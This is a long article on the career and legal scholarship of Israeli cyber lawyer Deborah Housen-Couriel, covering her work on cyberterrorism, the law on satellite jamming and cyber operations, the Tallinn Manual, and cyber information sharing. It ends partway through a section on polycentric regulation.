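# Deborah Housen-Couriel: Career and Work in Cyber Law

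## Education and career, from telecommunications regulator to cyber lawyer

Deborah Housen-Couriel is an Israeli lawyer who works on cybersecurity, data protection and space law. She runs Housen-Couriel Law Offices, which helps clients in Israel and abroad comply with the rules in these fields, and teaches as an adjunct professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and at Reichman University in Herzliya. According to her current biography at Hebrew University's Federmann Cyber Security Center, she is also a registered arbitrator and an editor of an encyclopedia of space law. Earlier, she spent about a decade in the Israeli government regulating telephones, cables and satellites, and she still draws on that law when she writes about computer networks.

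Cyber law is a loose term for the national and international rules on what states, companies and individuals may do through computer networks, and on how they must protect them. International telecommunication law, which is older and better defined, consists of the treaties and state practice governing radio spectrum, satellites, cables and networks that cross borders. Its main institution is the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which states founded in 1865 and which is now a United Nations agency. In an expert manual, a group of specialists sets out the existing international law on one subject. Such manuals are not legally binding, so their influence depends on whether governments and courts find them convincing. Housen-Couriel has contributed to two, the Tallinn Manual 2.0 on cyber operations and the MILAMOS manual on military uses of outer space.

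In the Federmann Cyber Security Center's *Interview with Deborah Housen-Couriel*, which dates from before May 2018, she explained how she connects cyber law with telecommunication law. She called Wi-Fi, GPS, submarine cables, satellites and mobile networks the "plumbing" of cyberspace. Telecommunication law already has substantial norms for all of them, and states have long acted on those norms. Her research therefore starts where the two fields overlap.

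### Training and early research

The fullest dated record of Housen-Couriel's career is the CV on the University of Haifa's *דבורה האוסן-כוריאל* page (the title is her name in Hebrew), whose latest entries date from November 2019. It lists a 1981 certificate in political studies from Sciences Po, the Paris institute of political studies, and a 1982 B.A. in history and anthropology from Wellesley College in Massachusetts. Some of her shorter biographies credit the B.A. to both institutions. She then studied law at Hebrew University, earning an LL.B. in 1987 and an LL.M. in 1994, and won the faculty's prize for public international law both times. Ruth Lapidoth, a professor of international law at the university, and the lawyer Yitzhak Molcho advised her master's thesis on international telecommunication law. She did her legal internship, which Israel requires of new lawyers, at the Ministry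 of Foreign Affairs.

Most of her early publications were about territory, elections and water, not networks. With Lapidoth and Moshe Hirsch she wrote *Whither Jerusalem?* (1995), about proposals and positions on the city's future. She and Hirsch also wrote a 1992 study, directed by Lapidoth, of elections in the West Bank and Gaza under Israel's peace initiative of May 1989. Her CV lists the work on water under her name alone: a 1992 study of the law of international water resources, a 1994 comparison of legal regimes for sharing them, and a 1995 paper on the legal and administrative aspects of setting up a regional water authority. She also wrote on the status of the Gulf of Aqaba and the Strait of Tiran, the waterway to Israel's and Jordan's southern ports.

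A shared river and the radio spectrum pose a similar legal problem, since several states use the same resource and each can spoil it for the others. Housen-Couriel described her move to telecommunications to the Federmann Cyber Security Center as getting "bitten by the cyber bug" before anyone used that name for it, and the thesis led directly to her teaching and writing on what became cyber law.

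### The Ministry of Communications

According to her CV, she worked in the ministry's legal bureau from 1994 to 2003 and in the Director-General's bureau from 2003 to 2005, as senior department director for regulation and international treaties in both. That makes eleven years, but in the interview she spoke of a "13-year stint" in the two bureaus. Tel Aviv University's *Adv. Deborah Housen-Couriel* and the Harvard Kennedy School biography also give 1994 to 2005. All three written records probably draw on text she supplied, so they are not independent confirmation, but they are more likely to be right than a figure she recalled in conversation.

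The ministry was then rolling out mobile telephony and national cable and wireless networks. It also had to find rules for the internet and for satellite consortia whose members now included companies as well as states. Other governments were facing the same questions. Housen-Couriel recalled that a good part of her job was finding out which regulatory models other countries had put in place and how far these conformed to international telecommunication law.

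In the middle of this period, she spent the 2000–2001 academic year at the Harvard Kennedy School on a Wexner Foundation fellowship and took a mid-career master's degree in public administration. She also worked there as a research assistant to Viktor Mayer-Schönberger, a scholar of internet law and policy, on the emergency preparedness of telecommunications systems.

Her CV also lists diplomatic work on the Oslo Accords between Israel and the Palestinians, the peace treaty with Jordan, and negotiations at the ITU and the World Trade Organization. According to the Harvard Kennedy School, she worked on telecommunications and spectrum management in the Oslo talks, which involves allocating radio frequencies so that transmitters do not interfere with each other. Tel Aviv University places her in the negotiations "leading up to the Oslo Accords" during her ministry years, but Israel and the Palestine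 Liberation Organization signed the first accord in September 1993, before she joined the ministry according to her CV. They signed the second in September 1995, so she most likely worked on that one. Israel signed the treaty with Jordan in October 1994, soon after she joined the ministry. The biographies describe her as a member of the delegations in all these negotiations, not as their leader.

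### From public service to private practice

After leaving the ministry, she spent 2005 and 2006 at the Reut Institute, an Israeli policy think tank, where she led a team of analysts on Middle East regional issues. From 2007 to 2014 she directed the Wexner Foundation's Israel Fellowship, the programme that had sent her to Harvard and trains senior figures in Israeli public life in partnership with the Kennedy School. Alongside this full-time, non-legal job, she developed her work on cyber policy. She co-chaired a committee of the National Cyber Initiative of 2010–2011, sat on a public committee on the cyber professions in 2013–2014, and held a fellowship at Tel Aviv University.

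Housen-Couriel's move from telecommunications to cyber law shows in a short working paper she wrote for the Herzliya Conference, an annual Israeli policy gathering (Housen-Couriel, 2011). She argued that lawyers had no agreed definitions of cyberspace, cyberattack or cyberterror, and that states therefore had no credible response to incidents. In 2007 attackers massively disrupted Estonian government and financial websites, and by her account the legal outcome was the conviction of a single hacker and a fine of about $1,400.

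She started with the definition of cybersecurity that the ITU had adopted in 2008. She accepted it as a frame of reference but found it too general, because it refers to protecting the "cyber environment" without making clear what that is. She thought the US Department of Defense had done better by defining cyberspace as a global domain of interdependent information networks, though it left out the people who run, use and repair them. She called for "a jus specialis rather than a jus de novo", meaning a specialised branch of law that grows out of what states already accept about the use of physical force, not an entirely new law. She wanted engineers to develop ways of tracing an act to its author in step with the legal rules on attribution. The three-page paper drafts none of the norms it calls for, but it already shows her preference for extending existing law.

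In 2014 she opened her own law office, and the CV also lists a cybersecurity project at the Prime Minister's Office in 2015. Her practice covered corporate governance, preparedness for attacks, data protection and retention, internet fraud and cybercrime. For a time she was special counsel on cybersecurity law to a New York firm, Zeichner, Ellman & Krause, according to her biography at Haifa's Minerva Center for the Rule of Law under Extreme Conditions. By the time of the Federmann interview she was concentrating on data protection for organisations that do business globally, especially under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which began to apply in May 2018. She mentioned working closely with an unnamed cybersecurity firm in Tel Aviv.

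In 2019 she became chief legal officer and vice-president for regulation at Konfidas Digital, a Tel Aviv consultancy. She already knew its founder, Ram Levi, who had been secretary of the National Cyber Initiative's task force in 2011, according to Tel Aviv University's *Ram Levi*. Fundación Bankinter's *Ram Levi* describes Konfidas as advising companies on cybersecurity strategy, with an emphasis on connecting the business and technical sides. The firm also manages the response to attacks as they happen. According to Cyber Week's *Eli Zilberman-Caspi*, the co-founder who heads that work has handled some of the most sensitive incidents in Israel in recent years.

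The International Institute for Counter-Terrorism's *Adv. Deborah Housen-Couriel* describes the legal officer's part of this work as legal planning and regulatory compliance in preparedness, data protection, corporate governance and incident response. Cyber Week's *Deborah Housen-Couriel* lists public health, transport, finance and telecommunications as the sectors she concentrated on. Legal and technical work are hard to separate in such a firm. Under the GDPR, for instance, a company that loses control of personal data generally has 72 hours to notify its regulator, so it needs legal advice while the technicians are still finding out what the attackers took. Housen-Couriel has certificates in the GDPR, and according to Forum Dvorah's *Deborah Housen-Couriel*, she was still completing the CISSP, a professional qualification in information security, when she wrote the CV.

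She has since left Konfidas, but the date is uncertain. The older Federmann Cyber Security Center's *Deborah Housen-Couriel* places her at the firm and lists an October 2021 conference as upcoming. The counter-terrorism institute's biography also places her there, and it uses the name Reichman University, which IDC Herzliya adopted in 2021. The Cyber Week and Forum Dvorah pages are undated. However, the center's current biography, Lawfare's *Deborah Housen-Couriel* and a Cybertech Israel conference page all describe Konfidas as a former post. Biographies like these are easily left out of date, but someone has to revise one for it to call a post "former". Most likely, she left after the middle of 2021 and several hosts never updated their pages. The CV shows her law office continuing alongside Konfidas in 2019, so she did not have to start a new practice.

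### Teaching, research and advisory posts

She has many university affiliations, which the biographies tend not to distinguish clearly. Most are part-time teaching posts, fellowships or board seats. The years below come mainly from the CV, so posts she held in 2019 have only a starting date.

| Institution | Teaching | Research | Advisory seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hebrew University | Adjunct professor, Faculty of Law, from 2017 | Researcher on cyber ecosystems, a project with MIT's Sloan School, from 2018 | Federmann Cyber Security Center, from 2018 |
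| Reichman University (formerly IDC Herzliya) | Adjunct professor, now in the Data, Government and Democracy programme | International Institute for Counter-Terrorism, from 2013 | *International Counter-Terrorism Review*, from 2019 |
| Tel Aviv University | Earlier teaching at the law faculty | Yuval Ne'eman Workshop, by 2011; Interdisciplinary Cyber Research Center, 2014–2016 | |
| University of Haifa | | Minerva Center, lead researcher on regulatory preparedness for cyber emergencies, 2016–2018 | |
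| Harvard Kennedy School | Lecturer in an executive programme on cybersecurity, 2016 and 2018 | | |

The two Tel Aviv fellowships are easy to confuse. The Yuval Ne'eman Workshop, which Isaac Ben-Israel launched in 2002, studies how science and technology affect security policy. The Interdisciplinary Cyber Research Center, now named for Blavatnik, is the university's dedicated cyber institute. *Deborah Housen-Couriel*, a page from the Indian think tank Gateway House, still described her as a fellow of the center in March 2018, two years after the end date on her CV. The International Institute for Counter-Terrorism lists both the Tel Aviv center and the Minerva Center among her past fellowships, so the sources disagree only about when the Tel Aviv center fellowship ended. Lawfare also lists her as an affiliate of the Ostrom Workshop's programme on cybersecurity and internet governance at Indiana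 University.

She was also a doctoral candidate at Haifa from 2017, under Amnon Reichman, with a thesis on information sharing in the financial sector. There is no sign that she finished the doctorate. Her current biography at the Federmann Cyber Security Center lists degrees from Harvard, Hebrew University, Paris and Wellesley, but no doctorate.

Her main international role outside the expert manuals was at the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, where governments, companies and other organisations coordinate help for countries building their cyber capacity. She joined its first advisory board and later chaired its Working Group D, which deals with cybersecurity culture and skills.

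### Papers on cyberterrorism

In her longest-running research post, at the counter-terrorism institute in Herzliya, she has worked on terrorism and the internet. In her first working paper on the subject, in April 2013, she argued that neither international nor Israeli law had settled what cyberterrorism is, and that this had kept both from developing definite rules. She thought the subject deserved priority because terrorists could do devastating damage to critical infrastructure, such as power or water systems, at relatively low cost to themselves.

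Israel then passed a new counter-terrorism law in June 2016. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Israel’s New Counter-Terrorism Law and Terrorism in Cyberspace* explains that the law contains no separate offence of cyberterrorism. The law defines a terrorist act as a crime with a political, religious, nationalistic or ideological motive, committed to spread fear or to coerce a government, that causes or is likely to cause severe harm to people, property, infrastructure or essential services. The definition applies regardless of the means, so it would cover someone who, with that motive and intent, cut off a hospital's electricity either through its computers or by bombing the generator. The law also widened the offences of incitement and of showing solidarity with terrorism, and critics objected that these provisions restrict free expression without adequate safeguards. Housen-Couriel returned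 to national and international developments in the field in *Cyberizing Counter-terrorism Legislation and Policy*, a working paper of September 2017.

Housen-Couriel wrote the third paper, *The International Cyber Terrorism Regulation Project* (Housen-Couriel, Ganor and colleagues, 2019), with four colleagues from the institute. It maps the laws, strategies and policies of 16 actors, made up of five countries (France, Germany, Israel, the United Kingdom and the United States), six international organisations (including the UN, NATO and Interpol) and five online services (Facebook, Google, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube). It sorts terrorist use of the internet into ten categories, adapted from a list of six in a 2012 UN report. Nine cover activities such as propaganda, recruitment, financing and gathering intelligence. The tenth, cyberterrorism proper, is reserved for online acts that cause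 physical destruction or loss of life. A grid of actors and categories lets readers compare, for example, how France and Facebook each deal with incitement.

The comparison turned up no common definition of prohibited terrorist activity, either between countries or between platforms operating in the same country. Most countries had plenty of separate measures and no overall strategy connecting them. The large platforms had meanwhile written their own policies. Housen-Couriel and colleagues credit them with robust progress on terrorist content, but point out that the platforms do not fully coordinate with one another or with police bodies such as Europol, and that they escape the oversight that constrains a government regulator in a democracy. Smaller platforms often lack the staff to have a policy at all. (The paper mentions in passing that artificial intelligence may help platforms find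 and remove terrorist content; Housen-Couriel has made no known dated public statement of her own about AI.)

They therefore recommend that governments, organisations and platforms agree at least on working definitions, even if official legal ones take longer. Small and medium-sized platforms should get how-to guides, checklists and training. All parties should share information about the rules they use and jointly develop tools for tracking and attributing terrorist activity, under the rule of law and with proper oversight.

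The paper is a first mapping, not a full comparative study, so it can show where rules differ but not which of them work. Its funding is also relevant, because the research network behind it was supported by the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, which was set up by Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube, four of the five services in the sample. The paper still criticises the platforms' lack of oversight, but its remedies favour cooperation and include no binding obligations for them.

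Its last recommendation, more attention to physically destructive attacks, has the least evidence behind it. Housen-Couriel and colleagues concede that terrorists had not yet carried out such an attack, or at least that nobody had openly attributed one to a terrorist organisation, and that terrorist groups might still lack the means. But they argue that such groups can buy the capability or obtain it from a state that uses them as proxies. They also cite a foiled attempt by Hamas to damage Israeli infrastructure in May 2019, and conclude from it that physical damage is "just a matter of time". A foiled attempt is good evidence that a group wants to cause such damage but rather weak evidence that it can. The case for preparing rests more on how much harm a single successful attack could do, an argument Housen-Couriel had already made in 2013.

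## Satellites, network shutdowns and the international law of cyber operations

Housen-Couriel argues that cyber operations travel over cables, radio links and satellites, and that states have already accepted rules in telecommunication law on how they may use and disrupt these. If so, a state that disrupts another's networks may be breaking a treaty it joined for different reasons, and lawyers need not wait for a special cyber treaty. She put the conclusion more cautiously in her interview with the Federmann Cyber Security Center, where she called the connection with telecommunication law "substantive, critical and informative" for cyber law as it develops, which makes it a source to draw on rather than a complete code.

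The argument is strongest when an operation disrupts the means of transmission, for instance by jamming a radio signal or cutting a cable. It is weaker when a fully working network delivers malicious code, because rules about keeping communications open mostly don't cover the content transmitted. Much of her own writing in this area is about satellites, whose radio links anyone with a strong enough transmitter can disrupt.

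### The 2012 article and the idea of convergence

She developed the argument in a 2012 *Israel Law Review* article, *Disruption of Satellite Transmissions ad Bellum and in Bello*. The US Department of Defense estimated at the time that well over half of its military communications used commercial satellites, so an attack on an army's communications could also cut off civilian telephone, internet and television services. Determining whether such an attack was lawful required consulting several bodies of law with different purposes.

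According to the abstract, three legal regimes govern satellite transmissions in peacetime. The first is the law on freedom of communication across borders, which is limited by prohibitions that no state may set aside, such as the prohibition of genocide. The second is telecommunications regulation under the ITU, which records frequencies and orbital positions and prohibits harmful interference. The third is space law, a group of treaties that make states responsible for what they and their companies do in orbit. The article classifies the types of hostile disruption and examines the three regimes and what they can contribute to *jus in bello*, the law on how force may be used during armed conflict.

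Each regime has gaps. ITU law largely exempts military radio. The Liability Convention, the space treaty on compensation, covers damage caused by space objects. Housen-Couriel asked the space lawyer Michael Listner whether it could extend to "virtual" damage, and he thought it could not. Scholars disagree about whether free communication across borders has become customary law, which binds states without a treaty. On the law of war, Housen-Couriel pointed out that a 2011 Red Cross report on modern conflict did not specifically address attacks on satellites.

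She uses "convergence" to mean that these regimes now apply to the same satellite, and that lawyers should read them together so that peacetime norms can inform the law of war. This is a method of interpretation and creates no new rules. It fits the preference she had stated in Herzliya a year earlier for extending existing law.

Her use of "ad bellum" in the abstract for peacetime in general can mislead, because *jus ad bellum* normally means the law on when a state may use force against another. Whether jamming breaks an ITU rule is a separate question from whether it amounts to unlawful force, and the victim's remedies depend on the answers.

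### What a state may do in response

Housen-Couriel turned to remedies in a paper for the 2015 International Astronautical Congress, *International cooperation in responding to cybersecurity threats to space missions*. It was probably the forerunner of her 2016 article in *Acta Astronautica* on state responses to such threats. The paper's abstract proposes a scale of countermeasures from mild to severe, in proportion to the damage. A countermeasure is a normally unlawful act, such as suspending a treaty obligation, that a state may take against another state that has wronged it first. It may not involve force. Unfriendly but lawful acts, such as expelling diplomats, need no prior wrong to justify them and are the mildest option.

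Housen-Couriel asked whether a false command sent over the radio link that controls a satellite might count as a use of force and so prompt a right of self-defence. The command might change the satellite's course and endanger it and other objects, so a purely virtual act could have physical effects. The UN Charter sets a higher bar, because it allows self-defence only against an "armed attack", which the International Court of Justice treats as a graver category than force in general.

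The same abstract counts companies as well as states among those who develop and enforce cybersecurity norms and standards in space. This makes practical sense, because companies design and run many of the satellites and are often the first to notice that something is wrong. She later proposed that they share what they notice, in *Information Sharing for the Mitigation of Outer Space-Related Cybersecurity Threats* (2021). But international law traditionally allows only states to take countermeasures, so a company under attack has to persuade a government to act for it.

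### A jammed satellite in peacetime

Suppose state A uses a transmitter on its own territory to jam a satellite that belongs to a company in state B and carries both civilian and military traffic. Such satellites are common. *Targeting a Satellite* (Nasu, 2022) describes one, Intelsat-22, which carries military communications for the Australian Defence Force and another 72 transponders for media companies, network providers and governments from Africa to Asia.

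In peacetime the clearest rule is Article 45 of the ITU Constitution, which prohibits harmful interference. Interference is harmful if it endangers a navigation or safety service, or if it seriously degrades, obstructs or repeatedly interrupts a radio service that follows the rules. Deliberate jamming easily meets this definition. State A's best defence is Article 48, which leaves states "entire freedom" over military radio installations, though they must also prevent harmful interference "so far as possible". In *The Legality and Implications of Intentional Interference with Commercial Communication Satellite Signals*, Mountin (2013) reads this as requiring little more than due regard for others, and adds that Article 48 does not settle whether military use exempts a commercial satellite from the ITU rules. Mountin, a US Air Force lawyer, relies on Housen-Couriel's article at several points.

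State B would first complain to A's communications authority. Under a 2012 amendment to the ITU's Radio Regulations, A must then establish the facts and take "necessary actions", but the ITU cannot punish A if it does nothing. In 2010 the ITU publicly urged Iran to stop jamming, its first such appeal to any state, but the satellite operator Eutelsat was still tracing interference to Iran in November 2011. Housen-Couriel cites an optional protocol on compulsory dispute settlement, so Mountin slightly overstates the problem in saying that the ITU system has no compulsory way of settling disputes. However, a state that expects to be accused can decline to join the protocol.

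B also has remedies under the general law of state responsibility. It can demand that A stop and make good the loss, take countermeasures, or bring the dispute to the UN Security Council or General Assembly. According to Mountin, states had not used these remedies against jamming, perhaps because they did not want to reveal their weak points or because they jam others themselves.

Space law adds little. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, states should avoid harmful interference with one another's activities, but a claim under the Liability Convention would probably fail because A has caused no physical damage. A similar problem arises under *jus ad bellum*. The Space Review's *When satellites are hacked* concludes from International Court of Justice cases that unlawful force generally requires physical damage or lasting impairment, which excludes most jamming. B therefore could not lawfully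 respond with a missile, though its case for doing so would be much stronger if the jamming caused an airliner to crash.

### The same satellite in war

If A and B are at war and A's army does the jamming, Mountin and Nasu reach similar conclusions from opposite presumptions. Mountin holds that enemies usually suspend treaties that are inconsistent with a state of war. Nasu presumes that war does not in itself suspend a multilateral treaty, and considers what each provision was meant to do. But Nasu reads Article 48 as exempting military radio installations entirely from the ban on harmful interference, so the ITU rule largely does not apply between A and B. This seriously limits the argument from telecommunication law, because it offers the least protection in wartime, when jamming is most likely.

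*Jus in bello* then applies, and much depends on whether temporary jamming is an "attack", which the law of war defines as an act of violence. If jamming is not violent enough to qualify, the rules on choosing targets mostly do not apply, and A is fairly free to jam. If it does qualify, A may aim only at military objectives, and the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the military advantage.

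Beaulieu (2023) argues that, on accepted interpretations, a satellite carrying both civilian and military traffic must be classified as a whole, as either a protected civilian object or a lawful military objective. Once its military messages make it a lawful target, only the rule against excessive harm protects its civilian users.

They also have few remedies. A state can claim compensation after the war, and prosecutors can bring charges for war crimes. Housen-Couriel examined the nearest precedent, NATO's 1999 bombing of the Serbian state broadcaster's studios in Belgrade. A committee reviewed the bombing for the UN tribunal on the former Yugoslavia, and the chief prosecutor decided not to bring charges. According to Mountin, A's ITU obligations continue towards neutral countries whose companies use the satellite, but Nasu sees no need to give those countries' interests special protection.

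Nasu's article is the most useful check on Housen-Couriel's idea of convergence, though he does not present it as a reply to her. He argues that *jus ad bellum* and *jus in bello* have different thresholds for what counts as a hostile act, which state is the victim or the enemy, and how far the interests of third states matter. The jamming example supports his first point, since an act that falls well short of unlawful force in peacetime may or may not be an attack in war. It is still sensible to read the regimes together to find all the relevant rules, but an answer under one does not automatically apply under another.

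Nasu also warns that some rules apply only in the setting where they developed. The law of naval blockade, for example, does not govern interference with a satellite passing through part of space. This poses no problem for Housen-Couriel in cases of jamming, because the ITU rules already cover satellite radio, but it matters more when the attacker uses software.

### The KA-SAT attack

In February 2022, as Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, attackers disabled modems on KA-SAT, a satellite network of the American company Viasat. They used a malicious update that cut off thousands of Ukrainian customers, according to ABI Research's *The Space Sector Is Being Targeted by Persistent Cyberthreats*. SpaceNexus' *Space Cybersecurity* reports that the attack damaged tens of thousands of modems across Europe, used by both soldiers and civilians.

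The KA-SAT attack obstructed a lawful radio service, which Article 45 is meant to prevent. But in the Radio Regulations, interference means the effect of unwanted radio energy on reception, and this attack used code. Hobe, Poirier and colleagues, in *Cyberspace / Cybersecurity*, distinguish electronic attacks, which target the signals to and from a satellite, from cyberattacks, which target the data on board. KA-SAT fits neither description well, because the attackers went after equipment on the ground. Article 38 of the ITU Constitution, a more general rule than the ban on harmful interference, fits better. As Housen-Couriel reads it, states must keep international telecommunications running and refrain from disrupting operations in other states.

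The law of war also applied. Because Viasat served the Ukrainian government and military, Russia could argue that the network was a military objective. Users in countries outside the war could respond that the harm to them was excessive, but only if disabling a modem counts as an attack. Lawyers disagree about when the loss of a device's function is enough to count as one.

None of this produced much of a remedy. Tepper, Shackelford and colleagues (2024) recount in *The Sixth Warfighting Domain* that Western governments blamed Russia, which denied responsibility, and that the United States did not retaliate directly. They argue that shooting down Viasat's satellites would have forced an American response, while a cyberattack was easier to deny. They conclude that the existing regimes are insufficient and propose a series of non-binding agreements, negotiated in several forums at once. They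 are criticizing the state of the law, not Housen-Couriel's account of it. The KA-SAT attack supports her claim that rules already exist, but it also shows that they achieve little when the attacker can deny everything and the victim's allies prefer not to escalate.

### Tallinn Manual 2.0

The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* is the most detailed attempt to apply existing law to cases like these. Housen-Couriel belonged to the International Group of Experts that produced it, according to her current biography at the Federmann center. The manual began with a 2009 invitation from NATO's Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence, a research and training institution in Tallinn. A first group of experts produced a manual on cyber warfare in 2013. A second group added the law that applies in peacetime, when most cyber operations take place, and the combined work appeared in 2017.

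*Tallinn Manual 2.0 on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Operations* (Schmitt) describes how the second group of experts worked. Specialists drafted the chapters, editors and outside reviewers revised them, and the group debated the results in three week-long sessions in 2015 and 2016. Every expert had to agree to the wording of every rule. Disagreements went into the commentary, which uses set phrases to show how many experts held a view. Jensen, a member of both groups, writes in *The Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017) that "a few of the Experts" normally means one person or sometimes two. He also says that, after criticism, the second group was more international than the first and included members from China, Japan, Thailand and Belarus.

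The Dutch government also invited states to comment on the drafts, and more than 50 delegations from states and international organisations took part. Their comments were unofficial, and the manual does not represent the official views of any of them or of NATO. The experts believed their rules reflect customary law except where a rule expressly refers to a treaty. If they were right about a given rule, it binds every state that has not persistently objected to it, but the obligation comes from custom, not the manual.

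Three rules deal with space. They concern peaceful purposes and the use of force, respect for other states' space activities, and a state's duty to supervise its companies and answer for what they do. A separate chapter on telecommunication law has four rules, which follow the ITU Constitution closely:

| Rule | Subject | ITU article |
|---|---|---|
| 61 | Duty to establish, maintain and safeguard international telecommunication infrastructure | 38 |
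| 62 | Suspension or stoppage of cyber communications | 34 and 35 |
| 63 | Harmful interference | 45 |
| 64 | Exemption of military radio installations | 48 |

Her biographies do not credit her with any particular rule, but the chapter shows that a broad group of specialists accepted her basic premise that telecommunication law applies to cyber operations. The chapter also carries over the weaknesses of the ITU rules, including the military exemption.

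### Internet kill switches

Rule 62 is directly relevant to another of her subjects, the "kill switch" a government uses to cut off the internet. She presented research on its legality at a Hebrew University conference on cyber challenges to human rights. She mentioned the talk in the Federmann Cyber Security Center interview but did not give her conclusion there.

Telecommunication law gives governments broad power to restrict communications. Article 34 of the ITU Constitution lets a state cut off private communications that appear dangerous to its security or contrary to its laws, public order or decency. Article 35 lets it suspend international service if it immediately notifies the other members. Mountin, citing Housen-Couriel, explains that this power comes from a state's control over information on its own territory and does not extend to communications beyond its borders. A government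 may therefore comply fully with ITU law when it shuts down its own network and sends the notices, but may breach it by jamming a foreign satellite to keep out its broadcasts.

Housen-Couriel wrote in 2012 that states had rarely used the power. Her example was Israel, which gave notice that it was suspending international telephone and fax services in the West Bank at the start of the first intifada, the Palestinian uprising that began in 1987. The example is awkward because the West Bank was under military occupation, and the law of occupation, which she also cites, has its own rules on when an army may seize communications equipment.

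The stricter limits on kill switches come from human rights law. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the freedom to seek and receive information across borders, and it allows restrictions only if the law provides for them and they are necessary for aims such as national security or public order. A shutdown that cuts off a whole population to stop a few people is hard to defend as necessary. Read alone, the rules on telecommunications infrastructure therefore make states seem freer to shut down networks than they are. This is a good argument for the convergence she proposed in 2012, which includes the freedom of communication.

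### MILAMOS and the law in 2026

Housen-Couriel also worked on MILAMOS, another expert manual. In the interview she said that McGill University, the University of Adelaide and the University of Exeter sponsored it and that she belonged to the group on outer space law. The group was working out the existing rules for satellite communications that depend on computer networks, both between Earth and space and within space. The Federmann center's biography lists her as a "Core Expert".

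The project published a volume of rules in 2022, the *McGill Manual on International Law Applicable to Military Uses of Outer Space*. It covers peacetime, including periods of tension, but not the conduct of war. A separate group produced the *Woomera Manual*, which covers armed conflict in space. States can now choose between two expert restatements of space law, besides the Tallinn chapters.

Governments have agreed on much less. The UN General Assembly has passed a resolution against destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles, but no treaty clearly bans jamming or hacking a satellite, according to The Space Review. A UN working group on threats in space ended without a report that all its members could accept. In *Self-defence in outer space*, O'Meara turns to existing law because arms control has failed, and Housen-Couriel also starts from existing law. But states have to agree on what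 that law means, and *International Telecommunication Law in the Perspective of the Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2025) still found no global consensus on how international rules apply to cyber operations. In *Dual-Use Satellites and the Law of Armed Conflict* (June 2026), Niiles was still examining the tension between the rules on targeting and a state's responsibility for privately run satellites.

In 2021, the NATO centre in Tallinn began a five-year project to produce a third edition of its manual, but does not appear to have published it yet.

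## Sharing information about cyberattacks, and the limits of hacking back

International law offers few quick remedies to the victims of a cyberattack, so companies depend heavily on warnings from one another. The first company hit may notice only a suspicious file, while others hold the rest of the evidence. If they pooled it, they could recognise the attack early. But a company that shares what it knows may expose its customers' personal data or its own trade secrets, invite lawsuits, or help its competitors. Housen-Couriel's doctoral research addresses this problem. According to the University of Haifa, it covers regulatory models for sharing cyber-defence information in the financial sector and analyses how a polycentric approach can balance the rights involved. In polycentric regulation, several partly independent public and private bodies make the rules, instead of one authority.

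### What companies share, and on what terms

In *Information Sharing as a Critical Best Practice for the Sustainability of Cyber Peace*, Housen-Couriel (2022) distinguishes tactical from strategic information. Tactical information helps defenders against a current threat. It includes newly found vulnerabilities, attackers' usual methods, and threat indicators (technical traces such as the digital fingerprint of a malicious file). Strategic information includes standards, intelligence and plans for responding to incidents. Individual analysts, companies in one industry, government agencies or states may share information, and they agree in advance which events call for a report. She leaves out exchanges with armies and intelligence services because most such exchanges are secret.

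Her main private-sector example is FS-ISAC, a non-profit centre for the financial industry that had 7,000 members in over 70 jurisdictions when she wrote. Members can submit information anonymously. Unless a member agrees to be named, software and then a human team remove all references to it. The centre passes a member's information to governments only with that member's consent. Its rules forbid members to exchange commercial information, because competing banks could break competition law by doing so. A four-level colour code shows how widely recipients may share each item.

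A centre's own rules cannot protect its members from courts or regulators, so legislation matters too. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 defines the threat indicators and defensive measures that companies may share for a cybersecurity purpose, and limits their liability for sharing them. Israel's competition authority announced in March 2017 that it would exempt such exchanges from antitrust sanctions under certain conditions.

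### A compulsory and a voluntary model

Housen-Couriel made the general case for sharing information about cyberattacks in Part 1 of a two-part article in the European Cybersecurity Journal (2018). In Part 2 (2019), she compared two ways of organising it, the EU's 2016 Network and Information Systems (NIS) Directive and Israel's Cyber and Finance Continuity Center, which the Ministry of Finance and the national cyber agency set up in January 2017. NIS was compulsory and covered many industries, while the Israeli centre was voluntary and served only finance.

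Under NIS, operators of essential services such as energy and transport had to report incidents with a significant impact "without undue delay" to a national authority or response team, which then decided whether other member states needed to know. The directive limited exchanges between states to relevant and proportionate information, protected commercial secrets and personal data, and did not make companies more liable for reporting an incident. Housen-Couriel thought these safeguards were the directive's great advantage, because companies could tell in advance what they were agreeing to. She also liked that it built on existing response teams, though she suggested the EU might eventually organise them by industry.

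Housen-Couriel thought the Israeli centre built trust more easily because its members were fewer and shared a professional language and many personal contacts. Its legal weakness was that it relied on two informal documents, the competition authority's statement and the national response team's operating principles. She thought it critical that Israel put such limits into legislation, and a 2018 bill on the cyber agency did address them. Banks had one firmer duty, under a Bank of Israel directive of March 2015, to share information that could help other banks. The directive left the details to later directives, which had not appeared by the time she wrote.

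Housen-Couriel's best evidence for the centre's value comes from the WannaCry ransomware attack of May 2017. A month earlier, the centre had told its members about the leaked American hacking tools that the attackers later used. During the attack, members exchanged indicators automatically and ran a simulation to find their own weak points, and the Israeli financial sector suffered relatively little. She says only that sharing may have contributed. Her sources are a presentation about the centre and participants' own statements. Without a comparable group of banks outside the centre, nobody can say how much difference sharing made.

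European rules have since moved some way towards the voluntary model. The EU replaced NIS in 2022. Article 29 of the new law (European Union, *The NIS 2 Directive, Final Text*) covers exchanges of information among organisations themselves, including information about near misses as well as actual incidents. The ECB's *CIISI-EU Community Rulebook* describes a European financial group much like the Israeli one, with an automated platform and regular meetings to build trust.

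### The polycentric approach and privacy

For the financial sector, Housen-Couriel would extend information sharing beyond banks and their regulators to anyone with useful information, including industry groups, technical experts, academics and ordinary customers. A customer who receives a fake message from "the bank" may notice a fraud before the bank does, and Housen-Couriel suggests that the reporting pages on banks' websites could feed into the industry's sharing platform. The rules would come from several sources, including legislation, industry standards and the contracts that members sign.

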